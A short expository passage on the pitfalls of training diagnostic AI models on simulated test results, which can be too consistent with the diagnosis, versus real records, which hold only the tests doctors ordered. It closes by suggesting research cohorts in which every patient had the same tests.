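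Simulated results may also be too consistent with the diagnosis. The pathology researchers checked their simulator by asking GPT-5 whether its results were reasonable for the true disease, and 84.8% passed. This check could count a realistic false negative as a mistake. If the blood test for C were positive in every simulated patient with C and negative in everyone else, a model would learn that one negative result rules C out. For real patients like this one, the probability of C after a negative result would still be 1.8%.

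Using only real results creates a different problem, because a patient's record contains only the tests that doctors chose to order. Li and colleagues tried a simulator that refused requests for tests missing from the record, and found that the model received too little information to learn from. Such a simulator could also teach the model to stop wherever the original doctors stopped, even if that was too early. Research cohorts in which every patient had the same set of tests would avoid both the invented results and the gaps, at least for the tests in that set.
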